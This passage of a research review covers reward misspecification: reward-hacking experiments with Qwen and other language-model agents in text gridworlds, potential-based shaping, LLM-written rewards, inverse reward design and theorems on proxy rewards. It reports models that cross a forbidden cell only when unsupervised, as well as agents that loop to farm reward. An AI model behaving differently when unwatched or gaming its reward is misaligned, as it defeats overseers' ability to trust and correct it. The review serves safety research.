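*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a related test of capability with language models. Çağatan and Zhao gave the models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments that Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Some of these have an *observed reward*, which the agent is trained on, and a *hidden reward*, which stands in for the true one. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four of the nine environments.

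In Absent Supervisor, an environment designed by Leike and colleagues, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. Crossing it always subtracts 30 points from the hidden reward, but subtracts 30 points from the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The best possible score is roughly 40. If we ignore the few moves the shortcut saves, the average scores should be about as follows.

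| Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never takes the shortcut | 40 | 40 |
| Takes it only when unsupervised | 40 | 25 |
| Always takes it | 25 | 10 |

After training, two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. These results are consistent with the smaller model always taking the shortcut and the larger one taking it only when no one is watching. The larger model does better on both rewards, unlike the large networks in the traffic simulator, but it also seems to have identified the loophole more precisely. The comparison is provisional because Çağatan and Zhao stopped the largest model's runs here before they fully converged.

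They attribute the failure to poor exploration, saying the models find the shortcut at once and never discover the safe route. That can explain why a model takes the shortcut under supervision, but not why it would do so unsupervised. Without supervision, the shortcut is the best policy under the observed reward, so even an agent that explored perfectly would choose it.

Boat Race, a gridworld modelled on the *CoastRunners* problem, has a different flaw. The agent earns as much by stepping back and forth as by completing laps. The track is a ring of eight cells, four of which carry arrows. Each move loses 1 point, and entering an arrow cell in the right direction earns 3. A lap earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$ points in eight moves, while stepping onto an arrow and back off again earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point in two. Both average half a point per move, or 25 points in a 50-move episode. The hidden reward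 is 1 for each move in the right direction and −1 for each move back, so its total over the episode is 50 for laps and 0 for stepping back and forth.

The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models both learned the back-and-forth loop, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned an observed reward of 24.07 and a hidden reward of 48.42. The observed rewards differ by only about 2, so a model that happened to complete a lap in training would have received little extra reward for it.

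Çağatan and Zhao also report reward hacking by models that had no training in the gridworlds, but that evidence is weaker. The prompts left out the objective and the reward. GPT-5-mini fell into the two-cell loop in Boat Race, but its observed reward was 9.43, well below that of the model completing laps. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. The rise in both rewards suggests that the model had not understood the task before. Qwen3-235B-Thinking's good hidden score in the off-switch environment is also misleading, because the model earned it by mistaking the tile that interrupts the agent for an item to collect and walking into it.

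The trained models also show how a small penalty for each move can backfire. In Island Navigation, the agent loses 1 point per move, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into the water. Smaller models learned to head for the water. The training method reinforces the attempts that score best within a group of four, and when none reaches the goal, falling into the water early loses fewer points than wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but this was not consistent across runs. The observed and hidden rewards are the same here, so this is a failure to learn rather than reward hacking. More training on the same reward could still make the problem worse, because the agent could learn to reach the water faster.

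Çağatan and Zhao tried to improve credit assignment with a method that gives each step its own credit by comparing actions taken from the same state in different attempts, but the models behaved as before in both Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation. When prompts encouraged exploration, the models still took the shortcut, only later. A bonus for more varied output made no difference at a low setting and produced incoherent text at a high one.

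### Potential-based rewards on simulated robots

If the trouble is the behaviour that a bonus makes worth repeating, potentials should help. Two studies of simulated robots compared them with ordinary shaping. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at the speeds and turning rates an operator commands. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and joint limits. They added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and a symmetrical stance. One version rewarded these directly at every step, and the other used the same three functions as potentials.

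Over ten runs of each version, potential-based shaping led to slightly faster learning and a slightly higher final return, as measured by the basic reward. The variance between runs was 0.946 with potential-based shaping, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. The basic reward alone had allowed a gait with the legs turned inward, which both kinds of shaping corrected.

The two versions differed more in the behaviour the robot learned. Its average body height was 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the 0.6-metre target, and 0.639 metres with potentials. The designers had picked the target by hand as a guide, but direct shaping made it part of the task. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With direct shaping, large weights reduced the basic return, most of all for the upright-posture term, because a running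 body has to sway and lean into turns. The same changes had far less effect with potentials.

Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem in one respect. They left the discount factor out of the shaping term because including it made learning unstable. A robot holding a perfect posture would otherwise lose a little reward at every step, since $\gamma\Phi - \Phi$ is negative when $\Phi$ is positive. The cost of this change is easy to work out:

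$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is a proper potential-based reward. The rest rewards the robot for being in a good state, with one hundredth of the potential's weight when $\gamma$ is 0.99. At ten times the tuned weight, this second part gives at most 0.1 per step for an upright posture, compared with up to 50 in the direct version. So the robot had no strict guarantee, but the remaining bias was small, which probably explains much of the robustness.

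A designer still has to think of a useful potential. Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model, which compares two images and picks the one closer to the goal. They trained a second model on these choices to score single images. They then used the scores as potentials for a robot arm in seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave. For comparison, they added scores learned in the same way directly to the task's reward.

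Potentials led to faster learning than the sparse reward on five of the tasks and slightly faster learning on the other two, drawer-open and door-open. Using the labels directly helped about as much with the window and the microwave. It interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a stove burner or flip a light switch, where errors in the labels could lead the arm to settle on a worse policy. Hand-written rewards were not always reliable either. For the button, the potentials outperformed a hand-written dense reward that used information unavailable to the agent.

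Label accuracy doesn't explain where direct use did harm. In tests on sample images, the vision-language model was right about 70 per cent of the time for the burner, where direct use interfered, but only 55 per cent for the window, where it helped. Always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5 per cent. The harm seems to depend more on which mistakes the labels contain and whether the arm can exploit them, which average accuracy on sample images doesn't measure.

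Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a source of labels whose error rate they could set. In 20 runs for each setting on the door task, labels that were right at least 60 per cent of the time sped up learning. When every label was wrong, the potential steered the arm away from the goal, and early learning was slower than with the sparse reward alone. The arm still learned the task and eventually did better than with the sparse reward. The theorem does not guarantee this improvement, and Müller and Kudenko suggest that even bad guidance may have made the arm explore more. If so, some of the benefit in the other tasks may have come from extra exploration rather than from the accuracy of the model's labels.

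### Rewards written by a language model

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the fault in the reward, or reported one because it was striking. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, came closer to observing ordinary mistakes. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short programs that compute shaping rewards for tasks with sparse rewards, and trained new agents on whatever it wrote. In a second version, the language model revised its program up to three times after seeing the results of short training runs. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes at the end of training, averaged over ten runs, for four of the thirteen environments.

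| Task | No shaping | Written once | Written and revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8: fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor: find a key along a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap: cross a gap in a strip of lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms: find the goal among four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

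Shaping helped most in tasks that have clear stages and that an agent almost never completes by chance. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without shaping than with shaped rewards, even ones that people had written and tuned.

One of the programs for DoorKey-8×8 had the same flaw as the bicycle's reward. It gave 0.02 for every forward step, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. With the agent's discount factor of 0.99, a long run of forward steps is worth up to $0.02 / (1 - 0.99) = 2$, while finishing earns at most 1.

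Wang, Tang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds to see how much success depended on the program and how much on luck in training. In DoorKey-8×8, the choice of program accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in success (interval 66 to 100 per cent). In the two robot-control tasks they tested this way, it accounted for an estimated share of less than 20 per cent, though the intervals were very wide.

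The gain from revision is less certain than it appears in the table, because the revising model had also received a list of common faults to avoid and the one-shot version had not. The researchers repeated the test with three language models on two tasks, giving both versions the same list and a full description of the environment. None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With Haiku on KeyCorridor, revision lowered the average from 52.1 to 46.5 per cent. Much of the original improvement may have come from telling the model in advance not to reward every step.

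The revision process included an automatic warning of reward hacking, which appeared when the shaped reward was high and the success rate low. It caught cases like the circling agent but also gave false alarms. In a test with only three runs, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 per cent. The warning also failed on two simulated running and hopping robots, whose tasks have no defined point of success. The program always recorded a success rate of zero, so the warning appeared every time, and the language model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward. Such a detector needs some measure of the true reward, but dense rewards are often used when no such measure is available.

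Wang, Tang and colleagues identify two recurring faults: other rewards that outweigh the reward for finishing, and misunderstandings of how the environment works. Their audit of the programs was qualitative, so it doesn't give a rate for either. Any rate would also depend on the instructions. With the fuller prompt, every program used in training passed automatic checks for invalid actions and undocumented inputs. Human designers' error rate could be higher or lower than a language model's, since they have their own habits and usually test and revise a reward before anyone else sees it.

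## Inverse reward design: the argument and its mathematics

A designer who tests and revises a reward usually stops when the agent behaves well in the tests. The finished reward is good evidence of what she wants in the situations she tried, but much weaker evidence elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a method. The robot infers which true rewards could have led a reasonably competent designer to write the reward it receives. It then plans cautiously where those true rewards differ, instead of simply maximising the reward it was given.

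"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, and she wants it to arrive quickly and avoid the grass where it can. She writes a reward for these terrains, and the robot behaves well wherever she tests it. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises the reward drives straight into lava when it meets some.

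Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour in the *training world*, the environment she had in mind. That world contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava, or one with a bonus for it, would have led to the same behaviour there. Her choice therefore gives the robot no grounds for preferring one of these rewards to another. It does count against a reward that favours grass, which would have sent the robot over the lawns in her tests. A robot that knows which world Alice had in mind can tell that her reward is reliable about grass and dirt but uninformative about lava. An early abstract of *Inverse Reward Design* gives a more ordinary example, in which someone writes a reward with clean roads in mind and the car then drives too fast on snow.

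Careful revision doesn't remove the problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that buys plane tickets. The designer would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. At first she rewards only a low price, and the program picks a 6-dollar flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and it correctly picks a 7-dollar nonstop flight. She has also forgotten to penalize overnight flights, but the program never wrongly picked one in her tests. She therefore thinks the reward is finished, and the next time the program buys a cheap overnight ticket.

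The same reasoning applies to some cases of reward hacking. Suppose a robot has two sensors for recognising the target, and they always agree in training, so a reward of 10 for a signal from the first sensor leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 10 for a signal from the second. In a new world, the robot meets a cell that the first sensor identifies as the target and the second as grass. If Alice based her reward on the first sensor, a robot that takes the reward literally goes to that cell. A robot that gives equal weight to both versions of the reward accounts for the possibility that the cell is worth nothing, and can look for a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

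### Interpreting a reward like a sentence

A listener who hears that some of the apples are red normally concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Linguists call it *pragmatic* interpretation when a listener considers what else the speaker could have said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw on two-level models of this, in which a speaker chooses words for a listener who takes them literally, and a second listener reasons about that choice. Alice corresponds to the speaker. The literal listener corresponds to a robot that maximises her reward as written, and the second listener corresponds to a robot that does inverse reward design (IRD).

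The meaning of an omission from the reward depends on the training environment. If lava had lain on the shortest path in training, Alice would have seen a robot with no penalty for lava drive through it. If she had then left the reward unchanged, that would be evidence that she didn't mind. When there was no lava in training, the missing penalty isn't evidence either way.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. In IRD, the observation is a reward that somebody wrote, and the robot has to work out what behaviour that reward leads to. IRD suits tasks that people can judge but cannot perform well enough to demonstrate.

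But the robot learns only from the behaviour that the reward produces in training, not from the reward's numbers. Suppose Alice expects gold in the new world and writes a large bonus for it, although her training world has no gold. The bonus doesn't change the robot's behaviour in training, so the robot disregards it. To prevent this, the training world has to include everything she had in mind when she wrote the reward, as well as the places where she ran the robot.

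### The designer model

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the *reward design problem* of Singh, Lewis and Barto. It has four parts: the true reward $r^*$, a world $\tilde M$ without a reward, a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of proxy rewards that the designer could write, and a model $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$ of the agent. The model gives the probability that an agent with the proxy $\tilde r$ follows the trajectory $\xi$, a path through the world from start to finish. The designer tries to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour scores best under $r^*$. In the inverse problem, the robot has the chosen proxy and the other three parts, and must infer $r^*$ from them.

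Designers make mistakes, so the paper assumes only that they are more likely to write a proxy the better the behaviour it leads to in the training world:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

The expectation is the average true reward the agent would earn in training if it were given the proxy $\tilde r$. The parameter $\beta$ measures the designer's competence. At $\beta = 0$ she picks a proxy at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best one.

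To make the inference manageable, they consider rewards that are weighted sums of *features*, such as the number of grass cells on a path. The reward for a trajectory is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features and $w$ their weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the agent's training behaviour under the proxy weights $\tilde w$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible set of true weights after the robot has seen the proxy:

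$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi')\, d\tilde w'.$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, the probability of $w$ before the robot saw the proxy. The integral covers every proxy $\tilde w'$ that the designer could have written, and $\tilde\phi'$ denotes the average features that each would have led to.

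The constant $\tilde Z(w)$ differs from one candidate true reward $w$ to the next, so the inference goes badly wrong without it. The usual constant in Bayes' rule covers all possible true rewards, and the formula above leaves it out because it is the same for every $w$. One of the conference's reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* at first mistook $\tilde Z(w)$ for this usual constant. Suppose the training world has one route over dirt and one over grass, and the designer can write either a proxy that reliably sends the robot over the dirt or one that reliably sends it over the grass. She writes the dirt proxy. The table gives the probability, in per cent, of three true rewards that were equally likely beforehand.

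| True reward | $\beta=1$, without $\tilde Z$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt route 1, grass route 0 | 1.8 | 48.7 | 66.2 | 86.5 |
| Both routes 5 | 97.6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 12.9 |
| Dirt route 0, grass route 1 | 0.7 | 17.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Without the constant, the robot would be almost certain that the designer values both routes at 5, because 5 is a large number, even though a designer with that reward would have had no reason to choose this proxy over the other. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for this because the same large number appears in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to a feature on every trajectory in training leaves the posterior unchanged.

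### Two ways to approximate the constant

Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly means working out how the agent would behave under every proxy the designer might have written. With ten weights and ten possible values for each, that is ten billion planning problems. The first approximation uses a random sample of $N$ proxies:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i),$$

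where $\phi_i$ are the features that result from optimising the $i$-th sampled proxy. (The published formula omits the first exponential, evidently by mistake.) The first term comes from optimising the candidate $w$ itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that including it helped in practice. A likely reason is that a designer whose true reward is $w$ could hardly do better than to write $w$ down, so this term is among the largest in the full integral, and a random sample might contain nothing close to it.

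Their other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with one over trajectories:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}.$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers a reward from the demonstrations. $\beta$ is larger when the robot assumes a more competent designer.

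The last column of the table shows the result of this method with $\beta = 5$, which differs noticeably from the exact one. A designer who doesn't care about the route has an even chance of writing the dirt proxy, so a single choice of proxy can never make indifference very unlikely. But someone indifferent would have only a 1 in 32 chance of taking the dirt route in five demonstrations out of five. The approximation therefore makes the robot more confident than one written reward justifies. The robot learns nothing about lava from either method because no training route has any.

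### Planning when the reward is uncertain

In a new world, reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A 4-step path crosses one lava cell, and an 8-step path goes around it. The training world had no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator of the posterior and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$, and its probabilities are the same as in the prior. Suppose the prior made lava weights of −6, 0 and +6 equally likely.

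| | Lava −6 | Lava 0 | Lava +6 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Go round | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A literal robot takes Alice's failure to mention lava as a weight of 0, and crosses, by 6 points to 2. A robot that maximises the average over the posterior also crosses, by the same 6 to 2. Averaging discards the uncertainty that the inference worked out, because it amounts to planning with a single reward, the posterior mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case:

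$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi),$$

where the $w_i$ are samples from the posterior. The worst-case planner compares 0 with 2 and goes round, as their robots mostly did in simulations of such worlds.

The robot would also avoid the unfamiliar cell if it contained gold, because the calculation doesn't depend on the cell being lava. It would then earn 2 points when it could have earned 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will eventually have to ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead of avoiding them all.

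The robot's caution also depends on the prior. Going round is better in the worst case only if the prior allows lava weights below −4. If the prior had covered only weights from −3 to 3, the robot would have crossed, because crossing would have scored 3 points in the worst case and going round 2. The prior must also include a reward close to the true one. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would match how Alice values grass, dirt and lava, so the posterior could not include the true reward.

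### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Suppose the programmer records the lava feature as the number of lava cells crossed minus one. The short path now counts as 0 and the long path as −1. The difference in reward between the two paths is the same as before under each lava weight, so the preference between them is unchanged under each weight, but the worst-case rewards have changed.

| | Lava −6 | Lava 0 | Lava +6 | Worst |
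|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Go round | 8 | 2 | −4 | −4 |

The worst-case planner now crosses the lava. With this way of counting, the lava path has a feature value of zero, so its reward doesn't depend on the unknown weight, and the safe path looks riskier. A planner that maximizes average reward would be unaffected, because crossing is better by 4 points in both versions.

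The designer can remove this dependence by choosing a reference and measuring every path against it under the same weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three references. If the reference is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average of the features from training, $\tilde\phi$, the robot falls back on behaviour similar to what it would have done in training. The third reference is the logarithm of the integral over trajectories, which means a path has to compare well with the alternatives under every reward. The choice of reference determines what the robot treats as safe, and the designer can't tell from the written reward which reference is right.

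The robot can also take the minimum separately at each step, which is more cautious. Suppose a path crosses one cell of lava and one of ice. One possible reward function gives lava −6 and ice +6, and the other swaps these values. Both give the path a total of 0, so the minimum over the whole path is 0. Taking the minimum at each step gives −6 for each cell, for a total of −12.

### Shaping rewards as evidence

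Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not apply their model to shaping, so the following derivation from their equations is not one of their results. They model the agent as nearly optimal, with $\pi(\xi) \propto \exp(\tilde r(\xi))$. A potential-based reward with a final potential of zero adds the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every trajectory from the same start. This multiplies each trajectory's unnormalised probability by $\exp(-\Phi(s_0))$, a factor that cancels in normalisation. The agent's training behaviour therefore stays the same, as do $\tilde\phi$ and the posterior. The designer can add such a reward to speed up learning without affecting what the robot infers about her wishes.

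A bonus that causes loops in training, as in the two-step corridor, is different. There, a bonus of 1 for each step closer made looping the best policy, although under the true reward looping returns 0 and going straight returns 4.95. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who wants the robot to reach the goal is $e^{4.95}$, or about 141, times as likely to write a given reward that leads straight there as to write this one. This amounts to assuming that a competent designer would notice the loop and reject the bonus, much as Randløv and Alstrøm did when their simulated bicycle rode in circles.

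If the designer keeps the bonus anyway, IRD won't correct the mistake. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that the true reward is only for reaching the goal or that each forward step really is worth 1. If the designer's only alternative was a reward that led straight to the goal, she would have had a 1 in 142 chance of choosing the bonus under the first possibility and would almost certainly have chosen it under the second. The robot therefore becomes more than 99 per cent sure that she wants forward steps for their own sake, and it keeps looping.

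IRD can help when a fault in the reward does no harm in training. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers to the goal, and it always carried five parcels in training. The goal was worth 5, as before, so a bonus of 0.10 per step closer did no harm. On a day with four parcels, a robot that takes the reward literally gets 4.16 for going straight and 5.03 for looping, so it never delivers them. A robot that uses IRD must also consider that only the parcels may matter, in which case going straight returns 3.96 and looping returns 0. If it weights this possibility and the literal reading equally, going straight averages 4.06 and looping 2.51, so it delivers the parcels even without worst-case planning.

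Equal weights overstate the support for the literal reading. If forward steps were worth 0.10 each, looping in training would have been almost as good as delivering, so the designer would have had little reason to prefer a reward that led to deliveries.

The model leads to wrong conclusions about some bonuses that a designer adds only to help a limited agent learn. A robot that can look just one move ahead needs the bonus of 1 to reach the goal in the two-step corridor, so a designer who knows the robot well may be right to include it. But if the robot interprets the bonus as though she wrote it for a perfect planner, which would loop, it concludes that she likes loops. The same error could arise with language models, because developers often add process rewards to help them learn.

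The reward design problem allows for such designers, because $\pi$ can describe any agent, including a slow learner. The error came from choosing a near-optimal planner for $\pi$. If $\pi$ instead describes a robot that looks one move ahead, the bonus leads the robot to the goal, and IRD correctly treats the bonus as evidence that the designer wants the goal reached. But each term of $\tilde Z(w)$ would then require a simulated training run instead of a planning problem. The robot would also need to know what the designer believed about its abilities, since she chose the bonus based on those beliefs. Singh, Lewis and Barto attribute the gap between the written reward and the true one to the agent's limits, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute it to the designer's. A real gap may have both causes, and the written reward doesn't show how much each contributes.

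### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what the parties should do in some situation that may arise. People can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they do foresee takes time and money. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that writing a reward is closely related to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe.

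A removal firm that charges by the box would earn more per hour if its workers threw the boxes down the stairs. They rarely do, even if the contract doesn't forbid it, because law and custom supply the missing terms. A customer would expect the firm to pay for broken plates, for example. A robot with an incomplete reward has no such terms to fall back on unless someone builds them in.

IRD identifies what the robot's instructions leave out but doesn't supply the missing information. It leaves lava weights of −6 and +6 equally likely, whereas a human worker would think her employer more likely to want her to avoid lava than to walk through it. This kind of knowledge belongs in the prior $P(w)$. A prior that reflected what people generally think of gold and ruined equipment would let the robot avoid the lava and still take the gold. But someone would have to supply that prior, because Alice's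 reward contains no information about gold or ruined equipment.

### A theorem about capable agents

Marklund and colleagues give a more pessimistic account of written rewards. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises a fixed proxy $\hat r$. The designer's true reward is $r^*$, and the environment is $\rho^*$. They assume

$$\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*,$$

meaning that once we know the true reward, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. The designer doesn't tailor the proxy to the world in which the agent will act. In IRD, by contrast, she chooses the proxy for a particular training world.

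Marklund and colleagues compare results with two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the best that an agent could do with no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by a random neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of maximising, with full knowledge of the environment, the best reward function that carries no information about the designer's wishes. Its value has mean $\bar V$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. They expect this result to be far worse than the first, because a highly capable robot could rearrange the world to pursue an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two levels.

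Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about $r^*$ that a proxy must contain if a capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The second factor compares two weighted coins, one that comes up heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The number $p$ measures how attainable outcomes are. In each possible environment, a capable agent could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging that maximum over environments gives one value per outcome, and $p$ is the largest of these values. It appears in the formula because the designer doesn't know which safe outcomes the environment will allow, so the proxy has to identify roughly $1/p$ of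 them for at least one to be attainable.

If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues estimate that far more would be needed for an agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that describing a single outcome, with all its prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

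By their own analysis, however, the second factor depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to find one. So the theorem shows how the designer's burden grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to attain, but it doesn't establish how rare or hard to attain they are in practice.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping helps little if outcomes in a group tend to be attainable in the same environments. Both versions apply to rewards that depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. They apply to a process reward only if the outcome includes the reasoning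 that the reward scores.

Caution alone doesn't exempt an IRD robot from the theorem. If actions have deterministic effects, a worst-case planner maximises $\min_w w^\top\phi(\xi)$. This is a fixed function of the trajectory, so it is another proxy built from the information the designer supplied. The robot could be exempt if the new world resembles the training world. Alice's reward then carries information about the new world, because she chose it to produce good behaviour in similar surroundings. Routes over dirt probably still lead to the target, and the robot can fall back on them. The less the new world resembles the training world, the closer the robot's situation is to the one in the theorem.

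Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful to a weaker optimiser. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and restraint lets the agent do better than $V_0$, as long as the uninformed policies that look equally good beforehand are not all equally good in fact. The restraint is a penalty for moving away from those policies, similar to the one Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used in their simulations. Because a restrained agent also achieves less, Marklund and colleagues recommend looking for ways to keep updating the proxy after deployment, for instance by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also hope that agents will ask such questions.

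### What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

IRD infers what the designer wants from something she did, and any such inference depends on an assumption about how people turn their wishes into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that maps rewards to policies and so contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $p(R)$. Without an assumption about the planner, this policy rules out no reward, because for any policy and any reward there is a planner that maps the reward to the policy. One example is the planner that returns that policy for every reward.

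A man who always walks round lava may dislike it and plan well. Or he may love lava and do the opposite of what would satisfy him, or want nothing and walk round it out of habit. Watching him in more places doesn't help, because each explanation can fit everything he does. Unless an agent trying to serve him assumes something about how he plans, it can't rule out a true reward under which its policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

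Scientists usually choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help identify what a person wants. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and just follows the observed policy is about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to include the detail of human biases. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned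 from observation alone.

The objection carries over directly to IRD. In the designer model, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $w$ changes nothing, because

$$\exp\big((-\beta)(-w)^\top\tilde\phi\big) = \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\big),$$

and the same holds inside $\tilde Z(w)$. A designer who wants the robot to reach the target and writes good rewards is therefore just as likely to write a given proxy as one who wants it to stay away and systematically writes the worst rewards she can. The evidence never distinguishes them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rule out the second by assuming that $\beta$ is positive.

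That assumption is easy to accept, because someone who writes a reward is trying to communicate and usually watches the result. Once $\beta$ is positive, the inference works as described, and uncertainty remains only about what the training world did not determine. The objection therefore shows that IRD depends on an assumption about designers, but not that the assumption is false.

A more serious difficulty is that the model treats the designer's mistakes as random, with more harmful ones less likely. People also repeat the same mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated errors mislead any method that assumes noisy but otherwise rational choices. Suppose a designer habitually rewards every forward step, and writes such a reward for two separate corridors in which it causes loops. With $\beta = 1$ and the same choices as before, each reward favours the view that she wants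 loops by about 142 to 1, and together they favour it by about 20,000 to 1, so more data makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, and leave biased designers and experiments with human subjects to future work.

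## Tests of inverse reward design and of its picture of the designer

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulation, where nobody wrote a reward for a task of their own. Later researchers extended the method and asked people to design rewards with it. Others studied how experts write rewards in practice.

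### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid world where a robot crosses dirt and grass cells to reach a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers compared the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell when it took the written reward literally and when it used IRD with each of the two approximations to $\tilde Z(w)$. One approximation samples other proxies, and the other treats the training behaviour as demonstrations.

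In the simplest of the four conditions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. In another, it had the two sensors described earlier, which gave conflicting readings for lava.

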